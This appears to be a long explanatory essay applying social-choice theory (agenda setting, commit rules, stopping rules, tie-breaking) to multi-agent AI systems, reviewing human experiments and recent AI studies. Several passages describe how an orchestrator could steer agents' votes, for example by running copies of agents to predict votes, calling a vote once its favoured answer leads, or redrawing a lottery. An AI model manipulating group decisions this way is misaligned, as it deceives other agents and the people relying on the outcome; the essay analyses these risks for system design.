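None of these models was written for AI agents, so applying them to an orchestrator is an inference. They require the agenda setter to know the voters' preferences, which an orchestrator could learn more easily than a human chair because it may write the agents' instructions and read all their messages. It could also ask for full rankings before the vote, or run copies of the agents to see how they would vote on a proposal. These methods would be less reliable if the agents' answers varied from one run to the next.

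Many systems would probably also have a single setter and a known last round. One program, the orchestrator, often decides what goes to a vote, and a limit on rounds, like the one in Kaesberg's framework, sets an end point. The orchestrator would lose some of its power if agents could make their own proposals, especially in the last round.

The agents are less likely to meet the model's requirements, because they may see only the messages the orchestrator forwards and may not know each other's rankings, the orchestrator's aims or the number of rounds left. Experiments are needed to show whether language models vote strategically at all. But agents that vote sincerely would be no safer in the four-option example, since the same three proposals lead them to w.

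An orchestrator that runs through a fixed list isn't adaptive, so sophisticated agents could hold it to x in that example. One that reads each result before choosing the next proposal is adaptive, even if it has no foresight or intention to manipulate. Suppose a developer programs it to propose, in each round, the option with the highest quality score among those likely to beat the current choice. This is the setter's strategy in the theorem, with the quality score as the setter's ranking. If the choice is manipulable and there are enough rounds, the option with the highest score wins regardless of how the agents vote.

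## Who gains from the rule that makes a choice final?

In the four-option example, a setter who adapts its proposals gets its favourite, w, if there are three rounds of voting. With one round, or with no last round, it gets y. The voters and their rankings are the same in all three cases, so the difference comes entirely from the commit rule.

### One offer against a default

The simplest commit rule allows one proposal and one vote, and the default stands if the proposal fails. Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, studied this rule in local referendums, where officials propose a budget and residents vote yes or no. In their model, only the officials can make a proposal. They want to spend as much as possible and know the voters' preferences, but the law sets the default.

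Suppose the median voter's favourite budget is 50, and every voter prefers whichever budget is nearer to their own favourite. If the default is 20, the officials can pass a budget of up to 80. The median voter likes 20 and 80 equally, and in the model an indifferent voter votes yes. Everyone who wants more than 50 also votes yes because they prefer 80 to 20.

| Default | Largest budget that can pass | Distance from the median favourite |
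|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 50 |
| 20 | 80 | 30 |
| 45 | 55 | 5 |
| 50 | No increase | 0 |

A worse default therefore gives the setter more power. Looking ahead doesn't help the voters, because no better offer will follow.

The exact figures depend on measuring preferences by distance. Romer and Rosenthal assumed only that each voter's preferences have a single peak, so the voter whose support decides the result may not be the median voter. But as long as the default is below the median favourite, lowering it never reduces the budget the officials can pass.

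Voters can therefore be better off if officials may spend some money without asking them. In the table, the budget is 55 when the officials are guaranteed 45, and 100 when they are guaranteed nothing. For the same reason, Romer and Rosenthal doubted a plan before the United States Congress in the 1970s to review federal programmes from a base of zero every five years. Its supporters wanted to cut waste, but an agency running a programme that most people wanted to keep could have used the threat of a zero budget to get more money.

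Oregon later changed the default for its school budgets. Before 1987, a district whose voters rejected its proposal often fell back to a very low budget or none. From 1987 to 1990, it could fall back on at least the previous year's spending. Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal, in *The twilight of the setter?*, found that the change made districts much less able to win large budgets by threatening voters with the default.

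A default can also create a cycle. In another of Romer and Rosenthal's examples, a highway department asks voters to pay for a bridge to replace an old one. Voters have single-peaked preferences over the cost of the new bridge, but keeping the old bridge isn't a point on that scale. A majority may prefer the old bridge to the median voter's favourite new one, while a different majority prefers some other new bridge to the old one. If anyone could make proposals, the group could cycle, but a single offer always produces a decision.

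Agents face a similar threat when an orchestrator offers them one plan and cancels the job if they refuse. The orchestrator may have more power than the officials in the model, because it can choose both the proposal and the default.

### The last proposal

In the budget example, extra rounds would make no difference if only the officials could make proposals. Once a budget of 80 had passed, a majority would reject any increase and the officials wouldn't propose a cut.

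The result changes if other people can make proposals. Bernheim, Rangel and Rayo (2006), in *The Power of the Last Word in Legislative Policy Making*, studied groups whose members take turns proposing. Voting otherwise works as in the four-option example, and everyone looks ahead. If there is a Condorcet winner, the group chooses it whenever a majority of members get a turn or any proposer likes it best. So if the median voter had a single turn, the group would choose a budget of 50, even if the officials made the last proposal.

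The last proposer can dominate when there is no Condorcet winner. Suppose five agents share a compute budget, and each wants an extra test suite for its own part of the work. A suite gives 4 units of benefit to the agent that wants it and takes about 1 unit from every agent, including that one. The suites for agents 1 and 2 take very slightly less than the others. The default is to add none, and agent 5 makes the last proposal.

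| Suites added | Agent 5 | Agents 1 and 2 | Agents 3 and 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 2 and 5 | +1 | +1 each | −3 each |
| 5 only | +3 | −1 each | −1 each |

If there is only one round, agent 5 needs two other votes, so it proposes suites 1, 2 and 5. If it also proposes in the round before, it can propose its own suite alone. Agents 3 and 4 know that if they refuse, agent 5 will win over agents 1 and 2 in the last round, which will cost agents 3 and 4 three units each instead of one. They vote for agent 5's suite, and in the last round agent 5 keeps it as the default. The other four agents would have been better off with no suites.

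Bernheim and colleagues proved that this happens in any such group of five or more if the last proposer gets more than one turn, or if more than a bare majority of members make proposals (at least four in a group of five). Giving more members a turn can therefore concentrate power. With one round, agent 5 has to pay for two allies' suites, but with four proposers it doesn't have to pay for any allies' suites.

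The theorem assumes that everyone knows the number of rounds and the order of proposers. In their 2004 draft, Bernheim and colleagues also worked out what happens when members know less. Their example is a group of five that draws its proposers at random, but never the same one twice in a row. With three rounds and a known order, at least 95% of the possible orders end with only the last proposer's project. The figure is still at least 80% if members learn each proposer's identity only one round ahead, as long as they know at least two rounds ahead when voting will end. If they get no warning of who will propose or when voting will end, the last proposer can lose the power to secure this outcome.

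The theorem doesn't cover groups of three, such as the reviewers of releases A, B and C. In a group that small, the last proposer may be unable to get even its own project approved.

### A decision the group can always reopen

Some groups have no fixed last round and stop when nobody can or wants to change the current choice. Anesi and Seidmann (2014) modelled this procedure in *Bargaining over an endogenous agenda*. They note that the European Union's Council of Ministers makes more than 80% of its decisions without a final vote.

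Ali and colleagues applied the model to the four-option example, with one setter who makes all the proposals. Suppose the current default is y, and the setter proposes x. A majority prefers x to y, but the voters know that if x passed, the setter would then propose w and a majority would accept it. Since a majority prefers y to w, the voters reject x and the group stays at y.

The setter would do better if it could promise to stop at x, but the voters have no reason to believe that promise. A last round makes it believable, because nobody can propose anything afterwards.

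| Number of rounds | Outcome if the default is z | Outcome if the default is y |
|---|---|---|
| One | y | x |
| Two | x | w |
| Three or more | w | w |
| No last round | y | y |

Ali and colleagues credit the general result to Anesi and Seidmann and to a 2011 paper by Daniel Diermeier and Pohan Fong. It uses what game theorists call a stable set. Say that the setter can move the group from one option to another if the setter and a majority prefer the second. A set is stable if the setter can't move the group from any member to another member, but can move it from any option outside the set to some member. In the example, the stable set contains only w and y. The setter gets its favorite among the members that a majority prefers to the default, unless the default is also a member and the setter likes it better, in which case the group keeps the default.

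Ali and colleagues proved that, for any finite list of options without ties, more rounds never hurt the setter, as long as there is a last one. They also proved that the setter never does better with no last round than with a single round. A setter therefore has a reason to create a deadline, for example by declaring a crisis or by tying the decision to another that can't wait. The deadline doesn't have to be known from the start. When the group divides a resource by simple majority, three rounds' notice is enough for the setter to get everything.

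A developer might limit the number of rounds just to save computation, but the limit would also act as a deadline and help an orchestrator that chose the proposals. If instead each round had the same small chance of being the last, with no limit on the number of rounds, the orchestrator would be in much the same position as if there were no last round.

The chance to reopen a decision restrains the setter only if voters look ahead. Sincere voters would accept y, then x, then w, and the setter would stop at w.

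The effects of reopening are also harder to predict when several members can make proposals. If nobody is indifferent between options and there is only one stable set, a chair who also makes proposals can't do better than to go last. In other cases, the chair may prefer someone else to go last. Anesi and Seidmann also found that a member can be worse off for having the right to propose, and that requiring more votes for a change can leave fewer lasting options. Their model has no equilibrium in simple, non-random strategies for Condorcet's paradox, so it gives no definite prediction for the three reviewers if all three can keep making proposals.

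### The first proposal to pass

Under another commit rule, voting ends as soon as a proposal passes. Suppose the company will keep its current release only if the reviewers reject A, B and C. All three reviewers prefer any of these to the current release, so if they vote sincerely, they accept whichever comes first.

The result is the same if the reviewers look ahead. Suppose the order is A, B, C. If the reviewers rejected A and B, they would accept C. The vote on B is therefore a choice between B and C, which B wins. This makes the vote on A a choice between A and B, which A wins. The first release wins in every order, because the only release that beats it would lose to the remaining one.

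When sincere reviewers voted on the releases in pairs, the release that entered last always won, but under this commit rule the first one wins. Someone who controls only the order has to know which rule applies before deciding where to put a favourite.

The rule also helps a setter who must fix the agenda in advance, as it did with the order w, x, y in the four-option example. Ali and colleagues show that, in general, such a setter can reach any option connected to the default by a chain of majority wins, even if the voters look ahead. The setter lists the chain in reverse, starting with the option it wants.

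Ali and colleagues proved that, for a given number of rounds, a setter who can adapt gets the same outcome whether a successful proposal ends the voting or becomes the new default. The result requires the rule to treat all options alike. In the four-option example, suppose that w, y and z can be proposed only as final decisions and x only as a new default. Starting from z, the setter gets only y, however many rounds there are.

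### Voting again until nobody changes

A group can also vote again after seeing each result, and stop when no ballot changes. In *Trembling toward Duverger*, Weigel, Berriaud and Wattenhofer (2026) proved that the voting may never stop, even with three candidates and six voters whose preferences stay the same.

In their model, each voter names one candidate, and the candidate with the most votes leads. All the voters then see the count and revise their ballots at the same time. Each voter believes that every other voter has a small chance of switching, and chooses the ballot that helps most in the most likely cases where one vote would matter. The table shows the votes for A, B and C in two groups of six voters, who all start by voting for their favourites.

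| Ballot | First group (A, B, C) | Second group (A, B, C) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 2, 2 | 2, 2, 2 |
| 2 | 1, 1, 4 | 1, 4, 1 |
| 3 | 0, 0, 6 | 3, 2, 1 |
| 4 | 2, 2, 2 | 3, 2, 1 |
| 5 | 1, 1, 4 | 2, 2, 2 |

In the first group, the supporters of A and B all have C as their second choice. After the three-way tie, they switch to C while C's two supporters switch to their own second choices. Those two then return to C, so all six vote for it. With C so far ahead, the supporters of A and B go back to their favourites, which restores the tie.

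The ballots cycle because the voters all react to the same count at once, not because of a majority cycle. C would beat each of its rivals four to two in head-to-head votes, so it is a Condorcet winner.

In the second group, B wins if the voting stops after the second ballot, and A wins if it stops after the third or fourth. Whoever decides when to stop can therefore choose between A and B, even though this group has no majority cycle either. A and B tie with each other, and both beat C.

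Most large electorates would settle quickly. Weigel and colleagues proved that if the top two candidates each start at least four votes ahead of everyone else, voters need only one revision. They all switch to whichever of the two they prefer, and then nobody wants to change again. With random preferences, the chance of failing to settle after one revision falls at least roughly as fast as one over the square root of the number of voters. This result helps small teams less, because a four-vote lead for two candidates requires at least eight voters. Earlier research found that this kind of voting settles if voters revise one at a time and ties are broken in a suitable way.

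These mathematical results assume that voters follow one particular rule. Language models may revise their votes differently, so the results show that such a loop is possible, but not how often AI agents would enter one.

### Stopping rules in two AI systems

Each answer from a language model takes time and costs money, so developers have a reason to stop a vote early. Liu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *EMS*, designed a system that polls agents in order, starting with those that agreed most often with the group on similar questions. It stops when the leading answer is ahead of the second by more votes than there are agents left to ask.

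With nine agents, the system first polls five. If all five agree, the other four can't change the result. If they split four to one, the system polls a sixth agent. If that agent joins the four, the lead is five to one with three agents left, so the system stops.

This rule can't change the winner if each agent would give the same answer whenever the system asked it. The order in which the system asks the agents affects only how soon it can stop. On five sets of test questions, the system asked an average of 5.84 agents instead of nine and used 44% fewer tokens, the units of text that language models process. Its average accuracy was 87.01%, the same as with all nine. Always asking five randomly chosen agents reduced accuracy to 85.59%, because the missing votes could have changed the result.

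One of the study's tables seems to contradict this. It lists cases where stopping early gave a wrong answer but the full vote would have given the right one. There was one such case among 254 algebra questions and seven among 198 graduate-level science questions. Such cases are impossible if both methods count the same answers and apply the rule correctly. Reported accuracy on each test is also identical with and without early stopping. The two methods may have used separate sets of answers, but the study doesn't explain the discrepancy.

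*Consilience* (Babu, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) is a system for managing discussions between agents, and its stopping rule can change which answer wins. Each agent received shared information and a private clue, and the group could find the right answer only by combining the clues. A controller, which can be a language model, chooses what happens next, such as challenging the leading answer or asking an agent for new evidence. In one version, it can also end the discussion and call the final vote. The answer with the most votes wins, and the agents' stated confidence breaks ties.

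The timing of the vote matters because the agents can change their minds during the discussion. In one of the study's examples, the shared information favours one apartment, but the private clues together show that another is better. A vote before the agents share these clues would probably choose the wrong one. In the study's tests, groups of DeepSeek-v4-Pro agents chose correctly in 7.7% of tasks when they voted without discussion, and in 95.6% after a discussion run by a language-model controller that couldn't call the vote.

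Letting the controller call the vote had no consistent effect on accuracy. The average across 12 models was about 80% with or without this power. With it, accuracy rose for four models, fell for six and stayed the same for two.

| Model used by the agents | Controller can't call the vote | Controller can call the vote |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 33.3% | 22.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 71.1% | 62.2% |
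| Qwen3-14B | 86.7% | 93.3% |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 86.7% | 95.5% |

Babu and colleagues conclude that early voting helps smaller models, by stopping a discussion before it drifts, and that larger models benefit from talking longer. Their results don't fit this conclusion well, since the smallest model lost the most accuracy and the two DeepSeek models both gained. The benchmark has only 65 tasks, so chance may explain some of the differences. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of timing, because the two controllers may have guided the discussions differently. A cleaner test would record how the agents would vote after every message in the same discussion.

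The language-model controller also sees how strongly each agent believes in each answer before it decides whether to call the vote. *Consilience* doesn't give it a favourite answer. But a controller that had one could wait until that answer was ahead and then end the discussion, without choosing the options or casting a vote.

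## How much power does a tie-breaking rule give?

Voting can end without a single winner. Suppose the three reviewers rank the releases ABC, BCA and CAB. If each votes for its favourite, every release gets one vote. Collecting the full rankings doesn't break the tie, because no deterministic rule that treats all agents alike and all options alike can pick a winner from them.

To see why, suppose such a rule picks A. Rename the releases so that A becomes B, B becomes C, and C becomes A. The three rankings become BCA, CAB and ABC. A rule that treats options alike must rename its winner too, so it must now pick B. But these are the same three rankings as before, held by different agents, so a rule that treats agents alike must still pick A. The rule can't pick both, and the same argument rules out B and C.

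*An Axiomatic Theory of Tie-Breaking* (Feys, 2026) extends this argument from elections to chess tournaments and football leagues. If the records don't distinguish two tied competitors, a rule that has to rank one above the other must use something outside the records. In a vote, this can be a fixed order of the options, an agent with special rights, or chance.

### Two options, and more than two

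With two options, majority voting nearly avoids the problem. Kenneth May proved in 1952 that it is the only rule that treats all voters alike, treats both options alike, and makes option A the winner if A is tied or ahead and a voter then moves towards it. May allowed a rule to declare a tie, but majority voting can't produce one if an odd number of agents all vote.

An even number of voters can tie. *Most Equitable Voting Rules* (Xia, 2022) applies the renaming argument to two agents who disagree about two options, and again no fair rule can choose between them. *Voting to Elect a Single Candidate* (Miller, 1997) describes two ways to force a decision. The rule can give one voter a casting vote, and so stop treating voters alike, or it can let one option win all ties, and so stop treating options alike.

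An odd number of agents doesn't prevent ties among three options. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) had nine language models label 1,000 items in each of several tests. The models could not tie with two possible labels, but with three they tied on 11 items in one test and four in another.

The economist Hervé Moulin found that a fair rule can always pick a winner from full rankings exactly when the number of options cannot be written as a sum of divisors of the number of agents, excluding 1 and allowing repeats. *The Smoothed Possibility of Social Choice* (2020) gives a proof.

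| Agents | Numbers of options with no fair, decisive rule |
|---|---|
| 2 | 2, 4, 6 and so on |
| 3 | 3, 6, 9 and so on |
| 4 | 2, 4, 6 and so on |
| 5 | 5, 10, 15 and so on |
| 6 | Every number from 2 upwards |

Five agents can still cycle over three options, but their rankings can't be symmetric among the options, so a rule can use some difference between them to choose one. When the majorities in a cycle differ in size, some voting rules resolve the cycle by comparing those sizes.

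A fair, decisive rule may still be a bad one. Suppose the three reviewers consider a fourth release, D, and all rank it last. With four releases, Moulin's condition allows a fair, decisive rule. But renaming A, B and C as before leaves D unchanged, so such a rule can only pick D.

### A casting vote can hurt its holder

Suppose the company makes the cost reviewer the chair. The reviewers vote at the same time, each for one release, and the chair's vote breaks any tie. If everyone votes sincerely, the three releases tie and the chair's favourite, A, wins.

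The game theorist Robin Farquharson showed in 1969 that strategic voters would choose C, the chair's last choice. Granic and Wagner explain why in *Where Power Resides in Committees* (2018). If the other two reviewers agree, the chair's vote makes no difference. If they disagree, whatever the chair votes for wins, either by two votes to one or on the tie-break. So the chair can never do better than to vote for A. Once the others expect the chair to do so, these are the possible outcomes.

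| | Speed votes A | Speed votes B | Speed votes C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety votes A | A | A | A |
| Safety votes B | A | B | A |
| Safety votes C | A | A | C |

The safety reviewer ranks the releases C, then A, then B. Voting for C can only change the outcome from A to C, which it prefers, while voting for B can only change the outcome from A to B, which it likes less. So it votes for C. The speed reviewer ranks them B, then C, then A. Nobody else is voting for B, so its choice is between A and C, and it votes for C too.

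By the same reasoning, A would win if the speed reviewer were chair instead, and B would win if the safety reviewer were. Each reviewer gets its worst result when it holds the casting vote and a better one when either of the others holds it.

The argument assumes that all the reviewers know each other's rankings, vote only for their own benefit, and expect the others to reason the same way. It also assumes that they vote once and can't make binding promises. If the chair could vote first and in public, it would do better to vote for B, because the speed reviewer would then also vote for B and the chair would get its second choice. Even under the original procedure, A can win if the safety reviewer votes for A and the speed reviewer votes for B. Neither could then gain by changing its vote alone. The argument rules this out only by assuming that the safety reviewer will see that voting for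 C is never worse for it than voting for A.

Human committees often don't follow this reasoning. In two experiments, Granic and Wagner paid 216 people to vote in committees of three with these preferences. The chair's favourite won 56% of the votes in the first experiment and 48% in the second, and the chair's worst option won 40% and 45%. In both experiments, only 37% of elections had exactly the votes the theory predicts.

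The casting vote decided 21% of the chair's wins in the first experiment and 42% in the second. In the rest, at least one other member had voted for the chair's favourite. This was usually the member in the safety reviewer's position, who lost €3 to €4 on average by not voting for their own favourite. Participants in the first experiment expected 55% of elections to end in a three-way tie, but only 14% did. In that experiment, participants followed the chair more often in the first two rounds if the chair had earned the position by doing well at a task, but this effect was gone by the fourth round. Calling the position "chair" made no clear difference.

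Secrecy may also protect a chair. In *The Bayesian chair voting game*, Granic found that when the other members don't know what the chair wants, the chair's favourite can win even if everyone votes strategically. His laboratory results closely matched the theory. An AI agent with a casting vote could be in this position if the orchestrator doesn't show that agent's instructions to the others.

### A fixed order of roles

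A system can also break ties by ranking the agents. *Voting Protocols as Coordination Mechanisms for Role-Constrained Multi-Agent Tutoring Systems* (Qiu and Gill, 2026) describes a tutor built from four agents, all running on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The scaffolding agent breaks a problem into steps, the misconception agent corrects errors, the motivation agent encourages the student, and the metacognitive agent asks the student to examine their own reasoning. Each agent proposes a reply to the student, reads anonymous criticism of all four proposals, and revises its own. The agents then vote without being told which agent wrote each proposal.

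If the vote is tied, the agents criticise only the tied proposals and vote again on them. If they are still tied, the proposal from the highest-ranked role wins. Scaffolding ranks first, followed by misconception, motivation and metacognition. Qiu and Gill say this order reflects common priorities in the design of tutoring software.

The experiment consisted of 1,200 simulated interactions, with 40 science and programming tasks, six types of student played by a smaller Claude model, and five versions of the tutor. One version was a single agent, and the other four each used a different voting rule, for a total of 960 interactions with voting. Depending on the rule, agents named one proposal (plurality), ranked all four, divided 25 points among them (cumulative), or marked every acceptable one (approval).

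| Voting rule | Final votes settled by role order | Wins: scaffolding | Wins: misconception | Wins: motivation | Wins: metacognitive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | 14% | 69 | 56 | 39 | 70 |
| Plurality | 10% | 61 | 42 | 30 | 89 |
| Ranked | 5% | 77 | 70 | 33 | 43 |
| Cumulative | 3% | 54 | 42 | 27 | 113 |

The win counts are misleading without the first column. Under approval voting, role order settled about 33 of the 234 votes, and the scaffolding agent won every one of those ties that included its proposal. It may therefore have won as few as 36 of its 69 votes without the tie-breaking rule, although its win count makes it look as well supported as the metacognitive agent. Under cumulative voting, role order settled only about seven votes, so the scaffolding agent won at least 47 of its 54 votes without the rule.

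Qiu and Gill warn about this, but their example doesn't quite work. They say the role order partly explains a total of 70 wins under approval voting. The metacognitive agent had that total, and it is the only agent the role order can't help, because it comes last and loses every tie it is in. It led the scaffolding agent by one win, and reversing the order could have made that lead large. Qiu and Gill tested only one order and leave others to future work.

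The study also does not show whether the role order was good for the students. Approval voting, which relied on it most, had the largest improvement in scores on the science questions and the smallest on the programming tasks, but the differences were small and came from few interactions. The percentages exclude ties that the extra round resolved, so they understate how often the first vote was tied.

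### Does any tie-breaking rule find better answers?

When a question has a right answer, a good tie-breaking rule might pick it more often than chance would. *Diverse by Reasoning* (Chetlapalli, Liao and colleagues, 2026) tested this with groups drawn from 25 language models that forecast real events. Some questions had yes-or-no answers, while others required a set or an ordered list of items. For sets and lists, the group chose the answer most similar to its members' other answers. Ties occurred in 22.3% of decisions on the simplest type of question and 80.6% on the hardest.

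The researchers had broken ties alphabetically. To test whether this mattered, they compared the scores from alphabetical order and other rules with the average score of the tied answers, which is what a random choice would earn in the long run. They used six committees and scored answers from 0 to 1. They also made up 300 arbitrary rules to see how much a rule could gain or lose by luck.

| Tie-breaking rule | Average difference from random choice | Committees where it beat random choice |
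|---|---|---|
| Alphabetical | −0.022 | 0 of 6 |
| Reverse alphabetical | +0.010 | 4 of 6 |
| Best combination of rules tested | +0.019 | 6 of 6 |
| Middle 90% of the arbitrary rules | −0.046 to +0.040 | |

Even the best combination's result was well within what chance could produce, and that combination included reverse alphabetical order, which has nothing to do with whether a forecast is right. Chetlapalli and colleagues therefore recommend breaking ties at random or reporting the average over the tied answers.

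These tie-breaking rules had a large effect on the reported scores, though they didn't select better answers. In the study's main comparison, a group of three models scored 0.302 and all 25 together scored 0.296. Ties decided 32 of the small group's 100 questions, and the way they were broken could change its score by 0.052, more than eight times its lead. With only two models, different answers are always equally similar, so a tie-breaking rule decided 72 of the 100 questions and the score varied by 0.209. Someone who chose the rule after seeing the results could make either method look better.

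A tie-breaking rule doesn't always give much power. *When Many Answers Are Valid, Voting Fails* (2026) studied a method that scores candidate answers on a seven-value scale, so several often tie for the top score. In seven of eight tests, always choosing the worst of the tied answers lowered accuracy by at most 0.6 percentage points. In most cases, the tied answers were probably either all correct or all wrong.

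### Five ways to break a tie

The main methods give power to different people or programs.

| Method | What decides the tie | Who could steer it |
|---|---|---|
| List order | An option's place on a list | Whoever orders or names the options |
| Role or casting vote | One agent's rank or vote | Whoever assigns the roles, and sometimes the agent itself |
| Lot | Chance | Anyone who can repeat the draw |
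| Another round | Agents that change their votes | Whoever runs the discussion |
| More voters | The new votes | Whoever chooses the new voters |

Breaking ties by list order takes little effort and gives the same result every time. It is also easy to overlook, because software may do it without anyone having chosen it. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* used a dataset in which 100 people had labelled each item. On 28 items two labels tied for first place, and the official answer depended on the order in which a counting program had stored them. Reversing all 28 tie-breaks changed the panel's measured accuracy by at most 0.7 percentage points. But in a tied yes-or-no vote, alphabetical order always picks "no", which would matter a lot if the vote were on whether to release a program.

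A designer can at least publish the tie-breaking order before the vote. *Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?* (2026) does this in a test of strategic voting, using one registered order to settle ties under every voting rule. A high place in the order can also end a vote sooner. In an example from *From Discovery to Decision* (2026), a system collects up to 16 votes. An answer that gets the first eight votes has already won if it is first in the order, because it can at worst tie. An answer lower in the order may need a ninth vote.

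A lottery gives each tied option the same chance, so it is the only one of the five that can settle the symmetric cycle without favouring an agent or an option. Whichever release it picks, two of the three reviewers will still prefer another. An orchestrator that could repeat the draw could keep drawing until its preferred option came up, so someone should fix the random seed, which determines the draw, before the votes come in.

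Another round helps only if discussion changes somebody's mind. In many of the tutoring system's turns, a different option led after the agents read the criticism, but some ties remained after the extra round. The three reviewers have fixed goals and already agree on the facts, so they would get the same result however many times they voted. Both the tutoring system and Kaesberg's framework need a further rule for ties that another round doesn't break.

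Adding voters works best for questions with a right answer. Nair-Kanneganti, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Increasing LLM Response Trustworthiness Using Voting Ensembles*, recommend asking more copies of a model if it is right more than half the time, though they consider a random choice only slightly worse. Ties become rarer as the group grows, but they still happen with 10 to 50 agents. A system can also report no consensus and leave the decision to a person or a default.

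More copies won't help if the tie comes from a consistent bias. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) asked judges to compare two answers four times, using two prompts and showing the answers in both orders. A judge that always picks the answer it sees first produces a two-two tie. With randomness set to zero, repeating the same request changed the verdict in at most 0.6% of cases, so asking again would almost always produce the same tie.

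If the agents disagree about goals, whoever chooses the extra voter effectively chooses the winner. A second cost reviewer would give A two votes against one each for B and C, and a second safety reviewer would do the same for C.

An extra voter is more useful if it has information the others lack. In *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (2026), five language models judge whether an argument is logically valid, and a formal logic checker makes the final decision when they split three to two. They split this way in 76 of 960 cases. The checker overruled the majority in 30 of those cases and was right in 19 of the 30, a net gain of eight correct answers. The checker could correct the majority because validity is a question of fact, unlike the choice between the three releases.

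## Has control of the agenda changed what human groups decided?

In laboratory committees, people who controlled the agenda have repeatedly moved decisions towards the options they wanted, though often less far than theory allows. The agenda's effect is harder to judge in real meetings and legislatures, because they seldom hold the votes that would show what the group would have chosen under another agenda.

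### A flying club chooses its planes

In the 1970s, Charles Plott and the legal scholar Michael Levine belonged to a large flying club that had to decide the number and types of planes to have. They explain in *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions* (1978) that they had their own preferences about the fleet and an opportunity to shape the agenda. Earlier discussions had cut the possible fleets from hundreds of thousands to a few hundred, but members still disagreed strongly about the remaining options. The club would meet once and decide by majority vote.

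A few hundred possible fleets are far too many to compare in pairs at one meeting. A chair can make the choice manageable by having members vote on one feature at a time, such as the number of planes and then their type. Each vote rules out every fleet that doesn't fit the result, and a member who wants a large fleet only if the planes are of a certain type may have to vote on the number before knowing the type.

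Even if the club chose exactly the fleet Plott and Levine wanted, that would not prove the agenda produced the result, since the club might have chosen the same planes under any sensible order of questions. Testing this would require the members' rankings of whole fleets, or a second club with the same preferences and a different agenda. Laboratory experiments can provide both. From theirs, Plott and Levine concluded that controlling the agenda alone can be enough to control a group's decision in some circumstances. They added that nobody yet knew how wide that range of circumstances was, or exactly which principles were at work.

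### Changing the outcome without a cycle

When a group votes on one feature at a time, it chooses between sets of options instead of single options, and a Condorcet winner can lose. In an invented example, a club of five members can buy all small planes, all large planes, or a mixture.

| Members | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | Small | Mixture | Large |
| Two | Large | Mixture | Small |
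| One | Mixture | Small | Large |

The mixture would beat either alternative by three votes to two, so there is no cycle. If the club voted on the options in pairs and members voted sincerely, the mixture would win regardless of the order of the votes.

Suppose the chair first asks whether the planes should all be of one type. Four members' favourite is a fleet of one type, so if each member votes for the answer that allows their favourite, the mixture loses by four votes to one. The club then chooses small planes over large ones by three votes to two. If the chair had first asked whether to buy only large planes, three members would have said no, and the mixture would then have beaten small planes.

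For the trick to work, the chair has to know how members vote on sets of options as well as how they rank the individual options. The two who want large planes rank small ones last. If they see that "one type" will lead to small planes, they will vote for the mixture, which then wins three votes to two. They might also vote for it without predicting the next vote, to avoid any risk of their worst outcome.

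Eckel and Holt (1989), in *Strategic Voting in Agenda-Controlled Committee Experiments*, studied committees with a fixed sequence of two-way votes. In these committees, an agenda setter who knew whether members voted sincerely or looked ahead could control the final decision. Subjects voted sincerely at first and became more strategic with experience. Holding several meetings with the same preferences encouraged strategic voting more than announcing how many members held each set of preferences. An agenda that relies on sincere voting may therefore work best on a group that meets only once, as the flying club did.

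### A member who can block amendments

The right to block proposals can also move a group away from a Condorcet winner. In Kormendi and Plott's (1980) *Committee Decisions Under Alternative Procedural Rules*, committees of five business students chose a point on a plane. Each student had a favourite point, did better the closer the decision was to it, and could earn credit towards a course grade. The researchers arranged the favourites so that member 2's would beat every other point in a majority vote.

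Seven committees followed ordinary majority rule, and their decisions were 2.2 units from the majority's point on average. In eight others, only member 4 could allow an amendment to go forward. Their decisions were about 50 units from the majority's point on average, mostly towards member 4's favourite, which was 131 units away from it. One of the eight still chose the majority's point exactly.

This pattern fits the theory, which predicts that a decision anywhere on the line between the two favourites can last. A majority will reject a move closer to member 4, and member 4 will block a move back towards the majority's point. The theory doesn't predict where on the line a committee will stop. Giving the same right to member 3, whose favourite was only 47 units from the majority's point, made much less difference.

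### Dividing a group into subcommittees

Almost four decades after the flying-club study, Plott helped design a procedure that could steer a group to any of several outcomes. In the experiments reported in *Mechanism Design with Public Goods* (Plott and Merlob, 2017), ten students had to choose one of 15 options. Option A was a Condorcet winner. The designer couldn't change the options or the students' preferences, but could assign the students and 14 of the options to two subcommittees. Each subcommittee chose one option by majority vote, and all ten students then voted between the two chosen options.

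One of the designs aimed to make the group choose B.

| Vote | Members | Options | Predicted winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| First subcommittee | 3, 4, 7, 8, 9 | B, D, F, I, K, L, N | B |
| Second subcommittee | 1, 2, 5, 6, 10 | A, C, E, G, H, J, M | G |
| Whole group | All ten | B, G | B |

The full group would have chosen A over any rival, but most members of the second subcommittee preferred G to A. This eliminated A before the final vote, where B beat G.

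Plott and Merlob rearranged the subcommittees to try to make B, C, F, H and K win, targeting each option six times. The target won 27 of the 30 votes. In one of the three failures, a subcommittee that was supposed to choose D chose A, which then won the final vote. The procedure thus depended on eliminating the strongest option early.

A second version gave each subcommittee a chair, who alone could second a proposal. The designer changed the chairs but not the subcommittees' members or options. Each target was the option favoured by the current chair of the subcommittee that considered A. The targets won only 10 of 30 final votes, while A won nine. Without the chair's exclusive right to second proposals, A would have been the predicted winner every time.

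Plott and Merlob had expected the chair's favourite to win about 12 times. A chair can block a move away from a favourite option, but a majority can also block a move away from A, and there may be other options that no majority including the chair wants to replace. The chair's right therefore allowed several outcomes but did not guarantee the one the designer wanted.

The conditions favoured the designer because the students couldn't talk to each other, didn't know each other's preferences and didn't know that the procedure was meant to produce a particular outcome. They mostly voted for whichever option they preferred in the current vote, as the design required. Members of real subcommittees could discuss their preferences and agree to keep A from being eliminated. But they might have no reason to try if they didn't suspect anything, and the students in the experiment considered the procedure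 fair.

### Proposers who take less than theory predicts

Even an agenda setter in a very strong position may not take full advantage of it when people have to look ahead. Agranov, Ali and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Strategic Complexity Promotes Egalitarianism in Legislative Bargaining* with students at the California Institute of Technology and the University of California, Irvine. In each game, three students divided a prize. One proposed a split, and two votes were enough to pass it and end the game. If the proposal failed, some versions of the game had another round.

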